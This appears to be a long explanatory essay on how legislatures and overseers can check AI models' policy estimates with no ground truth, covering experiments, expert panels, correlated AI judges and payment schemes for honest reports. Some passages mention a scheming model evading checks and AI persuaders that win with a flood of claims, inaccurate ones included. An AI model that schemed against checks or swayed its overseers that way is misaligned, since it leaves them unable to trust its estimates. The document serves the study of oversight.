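His experiment was the National Supported Work programme of the 1970s, which offered temporary jobs to people who had trouble finding work, such as former prisoners and school dropouts. The programme randomly assigned applicants to a job or a control group. In 1978 the men given jobs earned $5,976 on average and those in the control group earned $5,090, so the programme seemed to have raised yearly earnings by $886.

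LaLonde then set the control group aside and asked what economists would have concluded without it. He took his comparison groups from national surveys. Men in one of these groups had earned $21,554 on average, so a simple comparison implied that the programme had *reduced* earnings by $15,578. These men were better off to begin with, and economists had several standard ways of adjusting for that. But the adjustments gave widely different answers, many far from the experimental result. Some estimates passed the usual statistical checks and were still wrong, so an economist without the experiment would have had no reliable way to pick the right estimate.

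James Heckman and Joseph Hotz replied in 1989 that better checks could have eliminated the worst estimates. For example, a method that finds an "effect" on earnings from before the programme began must be faulty. Ten years later, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reanalysed a subset of the men with a longer earnings history. They compared each participant with survey members who had been about equally likely to join, judging by age, education, past earnings and similar facts. The experimental effect in this subset was $1,794, and several of their estimates came within about $200 of it. Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd showed in 2005 that this success depended heavily on which men and which facts the analysis included.

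The argument was still going on in 2024, when Guido Imbens and Yiqing Xu reanalysed the same data with modern methods. Once they restricted the comparison to sufficiently similar men, different methods all gave answers close to the experimental one. Yet the same methods tended to find an effect on earnings from before the programme, where the true effect was zero. A method can therefore match one experiment partly by luck, so it needs to match many.

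Researchers call such tests within-study comparisons, and there are now enough of them to distinguish better methods from worse ones. One of the better methods applies when a cut-off decides who gets help, such as a scholarship for everyone who scores at least 60 on a test. Analysts compare the students just above the cut-off with those just below it. Duncan Chaplin and colleagues reviewed 15 within-study comparisons of this method in 2018 and found an average bias below 0.01 standard deviations. The method works well because analysts know exactly how the two groups came to differ. An overseer can therefore ask a model which method and data support its estimate, because the method may have a track record even if the model has none on that policy.

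### Language models that predict experiments

The same test works on a model that gives only a number. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. In a typical survey experiment, some people read a message, others don't, and both groups answer the same questions. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate answers from people with various backgrounds, then calculated each message's effect from those answers. Across 476 effects, the predictions correlated with the measured results at 0.85 and were at least as good as those of human forecasters.

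GPT-4 could have seen some of the published results in training. But the correlation was 0.90 for studies that were still unpublished when its training ended, so memory can't be the main explanation.

However, the predicted effects tended to be too large, which a correlation doesn't measure. If three messages change opinion by one, two and three percentage points and a model predicts two, four and six, the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is twice the actual change. Such a model could help a charity choose its best leaflet, but a legislature that needs to know whether a law will eliminate 12,000 jobs or 6,000 would first have to correct the size of the predictions, using experiments on something similar.

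Field experiments, which measure what people do in ordinary life, are closer to policy. Yaoyu Chen, Yuheng Hu and Yingda Lu reported in 2025 that a system built on language models predicted the results of 276 field experiments from the economics literature with 78% accuracy. It was less accurate on subjects such as ethnicity and social norms. Because the experiments came from published work, some of the accuracy may come from results the models saw in training.

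### What a successful test licenses

If a model predicted the effects of forty cash-benefit trials before anyone saw the results, with a typical error of two percentage points, an overseer can reasonably attach a similar margin to its estimate for another town that can't afford a trial. The margin doesn't extend to a national scheme, because a trial with a few hundred families leaves prices, wages and taxes as they were, while a benefit for every family may change all three. The trials didn't measure the effect of those changes, so a model could predict every trial accurately and still be wrong about the national scheme.

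Governments also tend to choose cheap, quick and uncontroversial policies for trials, and to follow people for only a few years. A model's record on such trials may make it look more reliable than it is, for the same reason that a record on short-term forecasts may.

An overseer with some control over the testing can do better. Suppose a government is considering 100 local programmes and can afford trials of 20. It asks the model to predict the effects of all 100, then picks 20 at random to test. Random selection makes the tested programmes representative of the whole list, so the government no longer has to assume the likeness premise for this list. If the model makes no serious error on the 20, the government can be about 95% confident that it would make serious errors on no more than roughly 14% of the list. Random selection also protects against a scheming model, because nobody knows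 which predictions will be checked until after the model has made them. But the selection can include only programmes that the government could test in a trial, which excludes a national interest rate, a trade treaty and a military deterrent.

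## Expert consensus, human and machine

A state can't run a randomised trial of its own minimum wage law, but it can ask people who know the subject. Suppose the legislature shows fifty economists the model's estimate that a $17 minimum wage would cost 12,000 jobs, and forty of them say it is about right. How much more the legislature should believe the estimate depends on how good economists are at such questions and how likely they are to make the same mistake.

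### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out a simple case in 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists his assumptions: every judge votes for one of exactly two options, all are equally likely to pick the right one, they pick it more than half the time, and they vote independently of one another and of any outside influence. If each of n judges is right with probability p, and n is odd, the majority is right with probability

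P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k above n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k judges are right. With p = 0.6, a majority of 11 judges is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. Nobody needs to know the truth for the votes to improve in this way, which is what makes the theorem attractive where no experiment is possible.

Condorcet's jury theorem also works in reverse when judges are more often wrong than right. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time. On a hard-to-supervise task, where most judges share a bias, a larger panel is more likely to return the wrong answer.

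Even a very good panel will often look divided. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, consider twenty independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time. Their majority is almost never wrong, yet at least two of them dissent in 61% of cases. Under Condorcet's assumptions, the strength of the evidence depends only on the majority's margin. Each vote of the lead multiplies the odds that the majority is right by p/(1 − p), where p is each adviser's chance of being right. If advisers are right 70% of the time and the two options started out equally likely, votes of 8 to 6 and 2 to 0 both make the majority's answer about 84% likely.

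### Fifty judges worth three

Real judges are rarely independent. Most economists learned from similar textbooks and read the same studies, so a mistake in a well-known study can mislead many of them at once. Let r be the average correlation between the errors of two judges, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. If each judge's error has variance σ², the variance of the panel's average error is

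σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

A smaller panel of independent judges would do equally well. Its size is the effective number of judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For fifty judges whose errors correlate at 0.3, the effective number of independent judges is 50 / (1 + 49 × 0.3) = 50 / 15.7, or about 3.2. The denominator is the same factor that raised the number of forecasting questions an overseer needs when the questions come in related groups.

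Suppose each economist's estimate of the job losses is typically off by 6,000. The average of fifty independent estimates would typically be off by about 850. If the economists' errors have a correlation of 0.3 with one another, the average would typically be off by about 3,360, and inviting another 950 economists would reduce that only to 3,290. A panel of any size is equivalent to at most 1/r independent estimates, where r is the correlation, which is about 3.3 here. The legislature would gain more from a few people who use different data and methods.

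Votes behave similarly. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows that as a panel grows, the variance of the share voting correctly falls towards p(1 − p)r rather than zero, where p is the probability that a judge is right and r is the correlation between judges' votes. If p is 60% and r is 0.3, the share of correct votes in a huge panel still varies across questions with a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points, so most of the panel is wrong on many questions.

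The effective number is only a rough guide. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that it gives the exact reduction in variance only if all judges' errors have equal variance. The number also misses any error that is the same on every question, because a correlation measures only how errors vary. An overseer can calculate r only from questions with known answers, so applying r to the minimum wage question again requires the likeness premise.

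### Running a panel

The best-known procedure for combining expert opinions is the Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. It usually goes as follows.

1. A facilitator chooses the experts and sends all of them the same questions.
2. The experts answer separately, giving numbers and reasons, and don't learn who gave which answer.
3. The facilitator sends everyone the median, the range that contains the middle half of the answers, and a summary of the reasons.
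4. The experts revise their answers or keep them, and those outside the middle range explain why.
5. The facilitator repeats the last two steps until the answers stop changing much, then reports the median and the remaining spread.

Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, or to abandon a position without embarrassment. In one of the first exercises, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to reduce American munitions production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 and their last from 167 to 360. Nobody ever learned the correct number. The answers could have narrowed in the same way around a badly wrong one, because from the second round on, every expert had seen the others' views.

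In a Delphi panel, the first round is the better guide to how many experts reached a view independently, though the last round may be more accurate. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed 16 comparisons in 1999 and found that Delphi panels did better than a simple average of separate answers in 12 and worse in two. Researchers could score these panels because the questions had known answers. Discussion doesn't always produce agreement. Experts and superforecasters still disagreed about existential risk after four months of it.

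Other panels don't try to reach agreement. Since 2011, what is now the Clark Center at the University of Chicago's business school has regularly asked a few dozen prominent economists whether they agree with statements about policy. They answer on a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. The centre publishes each answer under the economist's name, along with a total weighted by confidence.

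Some of the statements concern counterfactuals. In 2012 about 80% of the panel agreed that American unemployment at the end of 2010 was lower than it would have been without the 2009 stimulus, and hardly anyone disagreed. In 2013 about a third agreed that a federal minimum wage of $9 would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, about a third disagreed, and most of the others were uncertain. A legislature that consulted only one economist could have heard either answer, so it is useful to know how the profession divides.

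Roger Gordon and Gordon Dahl analysed the panel's answers in 2013 and found more agreement on questions with a larger research literature. This may be because more research brings economists closer to the truth. But members who agree on these questions have probably read the same papers, so their agreement adds less evidence beyond those papers than the number of votes suggests.

### What expert skill rests on

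The jury theorem helps only if judges do better than chance. In 2009 Daniel Kahneman, who had studied errors of judgement for decades, and Gary Klein, who had studied skilled firefighters, asked when to trust an expert's intuition. They expected to disagree but settled on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what happens, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. A fire commander who senses that a floor is about to collapse learns within minutes whether that was right. Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence is a poor sign of accuracy, which is a reason to be cautious about weighting votes by confidence.

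Economists who advise on a minimum wage have little stability or feedback to learn from. The economy changes between one increase and the next, and they never see what would have happened otherwise. A strategist may see the results of only a few fifteen-year plans in a career. Theoretical physicists' colleagues quickly find mistakes in their mathematics, but the physicists get no evidence on whether the particles they propose exist. These two conditions apply to intuition, however. An economist who uses an explicit method can rely on that method's track record, for instance from the within-study comparisons that followed LaLonde's.

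Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* measured how accurately experts forecast in such fields. He collected about 82,000 probability estimates from 284 people who commented or gave advice on politics and economics for a living. Their forecasts were only slightly more accurate than giving every listed outcome the same probability, and less accurate than simple statistical extrapolation. Specialists were hardly more accurate than well-informed people from other fields. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many.

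If each economist is right about a policy 52% of the time, the majority of a panel of 51 independent economists would be right only about 61% of the time. Accuracy varies by subject, as it did between the specialists in nuclear proliferation and those in border disputes, so a majority is strong evidence only if the panel has a good record on that subject.

### Choosing between experts

In 2001, the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson who can't follow the technical evidence may reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He suggested looking at how well each argues against the other, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, any interests that might bias them, and how often they have been right before. An overseer who can't judge a machine's analysis is in much the same position, but not all of these signs apply to machines.

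Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence a layperson has for judging experts. Someone who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still check whether it happens on the predicted day. Track records work for judging a machine too, as long as the new question is similar enough to the ones it has already been scored on.

Goldman doubted that the number of people who agree with a claim means much by itself. If a guru's followers would believe him whether or not he was right, having a thousand of them makes him no more credible than having none. Agreement from a second session with the same language model is more like agreement from a follower than from a second expert.

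Credentials are weaker evidence of competence for a machine than for a person. A medical degree shows that other doctors examined someone for years, and a person who passes those examinations can usually also do a doctor's ordinary work. A model may pass because the questions were in its training data, or may pass and still fail at ordinary work that any graduate could do.

Bias is harder to trace in a model than in a human expert. A layperson can ask who pays a consultant, but a model's bias may depend on how the request is worded, so it can vary between users. The overseer can test for this by asking the model the same question in a new conversation with the opposite hint, which wouldn't work on a consultant who remembers the first conversation.

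Finally, Goldman thought a layperson could notice when one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, although he admitted this might show only debating skill. A language model can produce a fluent answer to any objection within seconds, so this sign is probably the least useful for judging a machine.

### Many teams, one dataset

Experts can disagree even when they start from the same data. In a study published by Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues in 2018, 29 teams analysed one dataset to find out whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias and nine didn't. The teams' estimates of the odds of a red card for a dark-skinned player ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 times those for a light-skinned player, with a median of 1.31.

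Nate Breznau and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2022, asking 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Of more than 1,200 estimates, about 58% were statistically indistinguishable from zero, 25% were significantly negative and 17% were significantly positive. The researchers recorded over a hundred analytical decisions, but these explained only a small part of the differences among the estimates.

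Critics argue that these results make the experts look worse than they were. Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl reanalysed the football data in 2021 and concluded that the teams had interpreted a vague question in different ways. Once the question specified which quantity to estimate, the results fell within a narrow range. Maya Mathur and colleagues replied to Breznau in 2023 that nearly all of the immigration estimates were very small. On that view, the teams mostly agreed that immigration had little effect and differed over whether the effect was positive or negative. An overseer can apply both points by specifying the quantity in advance and comparing the sizes of estimates instead of counting how many are statistically significant.

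AI systems can now repeat such studies at little expense. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran four language models 4,946 times on three datasets, including the football one. They fixed the quantity to estimate, as Auspurg and Brüderl recommend, but the conclusions still varied widely. On a dataset about television news and political opinions, the estimates ranged from negative to positive.

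The wording of the request had a large effect. In some runs, the request began by saying the hypothesis was implausible, while in others it encouraged the model to search for a favourable result. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between these extremes, depending on the dataset. An AI auditor rejected about a third of all runs, but large differences remained among those it approved. Only calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible had a more modest effect. However, *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports that AI analysts with opposing prior beliefs often reached opposing conclusions in four fields, so prior beliefs alone may sometimes have a large effect.

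Researchers disagree about whether human analysts' beliefs matter as much. Bertran and colleagues write that prior beliefs were only weakly related to results in the human studies. But according to *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, researchers in the immigration case who opposed immigration tended to find that it reduces support for the welfare state, and those who favoured it tended to find the opposite.

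Even without any hint, the same model with the same instructions and settings gave different results on one dataset in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026). A single machine analysis of the minimum wage is therefore one of a wide range of possible results, and whoever commissioned it may have picked the one they liked. A legislature could ask for a few hundred analyses and publish the distribution of results along with the exact instructions. But the distribution can still omit something important. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that about a third of the analytical decisions recovered from Bertran and colleagues' runs fell outside their fixed list, including one that changed a conclusion.

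### Researchers review a machine's papers

Experts can also judge a whole piece of machine research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two machine-learning papers that human researchers had not yet published. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments. Researchers who had worked on the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

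The reviewers clearly rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, and their first ideas resembled the researchers' own. But they tested those ideas on small or hand-picked data and gave them up too soon. One agent tried a few ways of detecting a certain change in the data, failed, and concluded that no such method could work, which its reviewer called a "proof by example" fallacy. A rerun of that question with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same faults.

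Reviewers who have spent months on a question can see such faults more easily than an outsider, but they also have reasons to prefer their own approach. These reviewers are coauthors of the study and knew a machine had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also say that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Two papers are a small sample, and newer models may do better.

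Ordinary peer review avoids some of these problems but is much noisier. Kirgis and colleagues note that the NeurIPS conference twice sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. A developer who submits many machine-written papers can expect some to be accepted by luck.

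The agents also asked other AI systems for reviews. A copy of the agent's own model never recommended acceptance. The AI reviews raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but mixed the serious ones with minor complaints. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that recommendation too much weight. Since both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

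Reviewers often lack the material to check a result properly. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of 24 automated research systems, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run.

### When the judges are models

A panel of AI models is much cheaper than a panel of economists, and it may look diverse if the models come from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on three tasks. In two of them, MNLI and SNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, it picks the better explanation of an event. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators.

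| Task | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

On MNLI, all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while nine independent judges would all be wrong on fewer than one, on average. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time instead of the 99.99% that independence would imply. Some items are ambiguous, so a "wrong" model may only have disagreed with most annotators. But item difficulty explained only a small part of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

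The pattern recurs in law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model chose the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but voting couldn't identify which model was right.

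A panel can do better than its best member. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 AI judges to check product labels, and the panel beat every individual judge even though it was worth only about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and at 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a judge from a new family helps more than adding another prompt. More accurate models may not solve the problem of correlated errors, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they tend to make more similar mistakes.

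*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved questions. At that correlation, the three models would be worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. This probably exaggerates how much they share mistakes, because Spiro defines error as the forecast minus the outcome. By that definition, two forecasters who correctly give every coin toss a 50% chance have perfectly correlated errors, even though neither has made a mistake. The models are also old by now.

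Disagreement between models, like a contradiction in a coherence check, is more informative than agreement. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, turn this into a score by measuring how surprising one model's answer is to another. Language models produce text in short pieces called tokens. If the second model gives the tokens of an answer the probabilities p₁ to p_T, the score is

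surprise = exp(−(1/T) Σ ln pₜ)

If one model says that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, that answer gets a high score when a second model gives "1942" a low probability. On the MMLU exam questions, a wrong answer got a higher score than a right one 73% of the time on average, compared with 59% when using the first model's own uncertainty and 50% for guessing. The test used small open models and questions with known answers, so the score may work less well on policy questions. It also can't reveal a mistake that both models make.

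### Experts who can only rule answers out

Some questions cross so many fields that no single expert can answer them, but each expert may still be able to reject an answer. A cardiologist may not know what a patient has but still be sure it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure a machine's accuracy from such rejections.

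Every question has K possible answers, exactly one of which is right, and each answer belongs to one expert's field. For each question, the overseer picks an expert at random and asks only whether the answer lies in that field. When the expert says no, the overseer records whether the machine had chosen the rejected answer. If q is the share of these questions on which the machine avoided it, the machine's estimated accuracy is

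A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four possible answers and a q of 90%, the accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. A machine with that accuracy picks one of the three wrong answers on 30% of questions. Rejecting a wrong answer at random rules out the machine's choice in a third of those cases, or on 10% of all questions, which leaves q at 90%.

Rejections carry less information than full answers, so the overseer needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many for the same precision, or about 3.9 times as many here. The method estimates how often the machine is right across many questions, but it can't confirm that an answer is correct when it survives a rejection. It also requires reliable experts and answers that exclude one another. A doctor can often treat diagnoses as alternatives, but a rise in unemployment may have several causes at once, and a labour economist and a monetary economist may disagree about whose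 field the question belongs to.

### After reading the machine's case

The fifty economists at the start of this section saw the model's estimate before they gave their own view. They would probably have seen its argument too. AI systems have become very good at arguing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants discussed a British policy issue by text with an AI or a human persuader. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points more than a chat about something else did. The AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, where people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, AI raised donations by over three times as much as professional canvassers did.

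The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across groups of persuaders, the average number of checkable claims per conversation predicted how far opinions moved, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. The share of false claims was barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had made things up.

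The participants were paid survey takers, not experts. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among those who knew more about the issue, but it didn't disappear. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on specialists. It reports that debate coaches preferred the system's cases to human ones. But coaches are experts in debating, not in the policies under debate, and the system's developers wrote the report.

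Five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline would do little to help a legislature that polls its economists the week after they read the model's report.

If all fifty economists read the same persuasive case, they can adopt its mistakes. If this raised the correlation between their errors from 0.3 to 0.6, the effective number would fall from 3.2 to 1.6. Their agreement with the model would be even weaker evidence, because some of them would resemble the guru's followers. But a good argument should change minds, and an overseer who sees only the final vote can't tell whether the economists learned something or gave in to repeated arguing.

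The legislature can reduce the problem by collecting each economist's own estimate, with reasons, before anyone sees the model's. It can then show the model's case to a randomly chosen half of the panel and compare how much the estimates change in each half. A strict length limit on the case would also reduce the advantage the model gains from writing at length and leave the economists time to check its claims.

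## Rewarding honest reports when the answer will never be known

A legislature that asks fifty economists about a $17 minimum wage cannot pay them for accuracy, because the right answer will never be known. A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best strategy by comparing a stated probability with an outcome, so it cannot be used here. If the legislature pays a flat fee instead, an economist who writes down the first number that comes to mind earns as much as one who spends a week with the data.

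If there is any chance of a later check, the legislature should use it. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025), a sceptical review of more than 25 payment schemes, points out that a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty when it applies only with some probability. Experts who predict whether ten studies will replicate have a reason to be honest about all ten if someone may repeat any one of them. But this doesn't help with a question that nobody can ever check, or one about a disaster that would make the payment worthless. For those questions, economists and computer scientists have proposed scoring each report against other people's reports.

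The simplest way to reward reports without knowing the right answer is to reward people for giving the same answer. In a 2004 computer game by Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish, two players labelled the same picture and scored if their labels matched. The game produced many labels cheaply, but a player who recognised an Iberian lynx did better to type "lynx", because the partner probably didn't know the species. Rewarding matches therefore discourages people from reporting what only they know, which is often what an overseer consults an expert to learn.

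### Peer prediction

In 2005 Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser suggested paying participants according to how well their reports predict a colleague's. Each participant states only a finding. From that finding, the overseer calculates how likely a colleague is to report the same thing, then scores this probability against what the colleague actually reports.

Suppose everyone starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the law would cost many jobs. Each economist then studies different data and reaches the right conclusion 80% of the time. By Bayes' theorem, an economist whose data point to many lost jobs should put the chance that a colleague's data also point to many at 38%. An economist whose data point to few should put it at 22%.

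If the legislature paid for matching answers, the first economist would do best to say "few", since a colleague will probably say that. Under peer prediction, each answer enters a forecast of the chance that the colleague says "many": 38% if the economist answers "many" and 22% if the economist answers "few". The economist believes the chance is 38%, so the honest answer, "many", has an expected Brier score of 0.237, compared with 0.265 for "few" (lower is better).

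This calculation assumes that the colleague is honest. No one gains by lying if everyone else is honest, so honesty is what game theorists call an equilibrium. The legislature also has to know the 10% and the 80%, and the economists have to start with the same belief, respond to evidence in the same way, and make independent errors. Lehmann thinks an overseer is unlikely to know this much about people's beliefs in most real applications.

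### The Bayesian truth serum

The psychologist Drazen Prelec published a scheme in 2004 that doesn't require the overseer to know the starting beliefs. Participants choose an answer and also predict what share of the panel will choose each answer. In its simplest form, someone who chooses answer k receives

score = ln(xₖ / ȳₖ) + Σⱼ xⱼ ln(yⱼ / xⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the share of the panel that chose answer j, yⱼ is the share this participant predicted, and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for answer k. The first term rewards answers that are more common than the panel predicted. The second is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

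Suppose 40% of economists would answer "many" if the job losses were large, and 10% if they were small. Everyone initially thinks the two cases equally likely. After studying the data, economists who conclude "many" should predict that 34% of the panel will say "many", and those who conclude "few" should predict 22%. If the losses are large, the rounded scores are as follows.

| Answer | Share choosing it | Geometric mean of predictions | First term | Second term | Score |
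|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many | 40% | 26.2% | 0.424 | −0.008 | 0.416 |
| Few | 60% | 73.0% | −0.196 | −0.082 | −0.277 |

The economists don't know which case they are in when they answer. But an economist who finds evidence of large losses has reason to think that others have found it too, and so expects "many" to be more common than the rest of the panel predicts. In the example, an economist who concluded "many" expects a first term of 0.17 for saying so and −0.12 for saying "few". Answering honestly is again an equilibrium, provided that the panel is large and its members share a starting belief.

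The same two questions can also be used to choose an answer. The "surprisingly popular" rule, which Prelec and colleagues published in 2017, picks the answer that was more common than the panel predicted. On average, the economists predicted that 27% would say "many", but 40% did, so the rule picks "many" even though most said "few". A real example is the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" Many people wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg expect to be outnumbered, so "no" is more popular than predicted.

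The rule works only if a minority knows the right answer and can predict the majority's mistake. In the original tests it gave the right answer more often than a majority vote or a vote weighted by confidence. But Lehmann reports that in 2022 Tom Wilkening and colleagues found no significant improvement over either, and that the rule did little better than simpler methods in three other studies.

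In 2019 researchers used the truth serum to score experts' forecasts of energy prices. Experts who predicted that Australian oil prices would rise by 11% to 25% got a high score, as did those who predicted a rise of more than 50%, but those who predicted something in between got a negative score. This makes no sense if the scores measure accuracy, and Lehmann takes it as a sign that the scheme's assumptions were false.

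### Predicting another skilled team

Reciprocal scoring is much easier to explain. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe how an organiser randomly assigns highly accurate forecasters to separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. Closer predictions earn higher payments. Forecasters can learn within days how well they predicted the other team's forecast for a pandemic 25 years away.

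If the other team is working hard to find the truth, the best way to predict its median is to do the same, but if its members are copying a well-known estimate, the best prediction is that estimate. Karger and colleagues therefore want ground rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical or unattractive. They treat these scores as a "silver standard" and would trust them only where they have been shown to reduce noise or bias or to help predict real outcomes.

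In 2021, Ezra Karger and other researchers ran a randomised trial in which 1,284 people recruited online made forecasts on ten questions. One group received a flat fee, another earned more for being close to the outcome, and a third earned more for predicting the forecasts of superforecasters. The third group was significantly more accurate than the first. It was only slightly less accurate than the second, and that difference could easily be due to chance. It also spent as much time and consulted as many sources as the second group.

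This is the most encouraging result for any of the four schemes, but Lehmann notes that the trial didn't quite test reciprocal scoring. The participants predicted the answers of people they had good reason to think were better informed, and those people did not predict theirs in return. In a second study, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how many COVID-19 deaths various policies would prevent. The teams' median estimates were fairly similar, but nobody knows the true effects, so the study shows only that the procedure can be carried out.

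Like the picture game, reciprocal scoring can discourage people from reporting private knowledge. Suppose an economist has unpublished payroll data that point to heavy job losses. If the other team can't have seen the data, ignoring them will help the economist predict that team's median.

### A market that settles itself

In an ordinary prediction market, people bet on an event and the market pays out once the outcome is known. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, replace the outcome with the last participant's report. People arrive one at a time, see all earlier reports, and state a probability. After each report the market closes with a fixed small probability, so nobody knows who will be last. The last k participants get a flat fee, and everyone else receives

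payment = r ln(q / q′) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q) / (1 − q′))

where q is the participant's probability, q′ is the one before it, and r is the final one. Someone who moves the market from 30% to 40% earns 0.067 if it closes at 50% and loses 0.022 if it closes back at 30%. The formula rewards people for moving the market towards its final value.

The last participant knows everything that earlier participants revealed, plus something more. People who expect someone better informed to report honestly can't predict whether that report will be higher or lower than their own belief. If they could, they would already have changed their minds. So their best forecast of the final report is their own honest probability.

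However, the last participant also sees each earlier report, and someone could try to mislead them with a false one. The flat fee for the last k people deals with this, because it guarantees that at least k reports separate any scored participant from the end. With enough independent evidence arriving in between, one false report hardly matters. Srinivasan and colleagues derive a limit on how far a participant's expectation of the final report can differ from that participant's own belief. If each person's evidence points the right way with probability a, and a is above one half, the limit is

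¼ × (a/(1 − a) − (1 − a)/a) × (2√(a(1 − a)))ᵏ

Bringing this below one percentage point takes 21 later participants if a is 80%, but 149 if a is 60%. These are worst-case figures, so fewer might be enough in practice. Still, the design seems to need more participants on subjects where each person knows less, such as long-range strategy.

The proof also assumes that participants share a starting belief, don't mind risk, and have evidence that is independent once the truth is fixed. Srinivasan and colleagues report no experiments and call testing the design the most important next step. Others have tested simpler, self-settling markets, which pay according to their own closing price. In a 2020 experiment, participants drew balls from an urn and traded on its contents, and the self-settling market was as accurate as an ordinary one. But few participants passed a test of whether they understood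 the rules, so they may not have noticed the difference between the two markets. In a 2012 experiment with 78 people, three self-settling designs did slightly worse than an ordinary market, and on yes-or-no questions all three were no better than chance.

### What people do when the payment depends on other people

Lehmann thinks a payment scheme has to do better than asking people without rewarding particular answers, because that is what overseers do now. People paid a flat fee are often honest anyway, so rewarding particular answers can make things worse.

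In 2014, Alice Gao and colleagues had online workers play a simple peer prediction game over many rounds. The workers soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more than the truth, while a control group paid a flat fee reported more honestly. The game was unusually easy to exploit, and honesty took no effort because players only had to pass on a signal they had been given. A flat fee should work less well when finding the answer takes effort.

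Aurélien Baillon and colleagues tested this with a related scheme called peer betting. Participants had to identify which of two boxes of marbles was the right one, and could earn each extra clue by doing a tedious task. People who bet on the actual answer did the most tasks, people who bet on other people's answers did fewer, and people paid a flat fee did the fewest. More clues led to more correct answers. Rewards based on other people's reports can therefore motivate effort, though less than rewards based on the truth.

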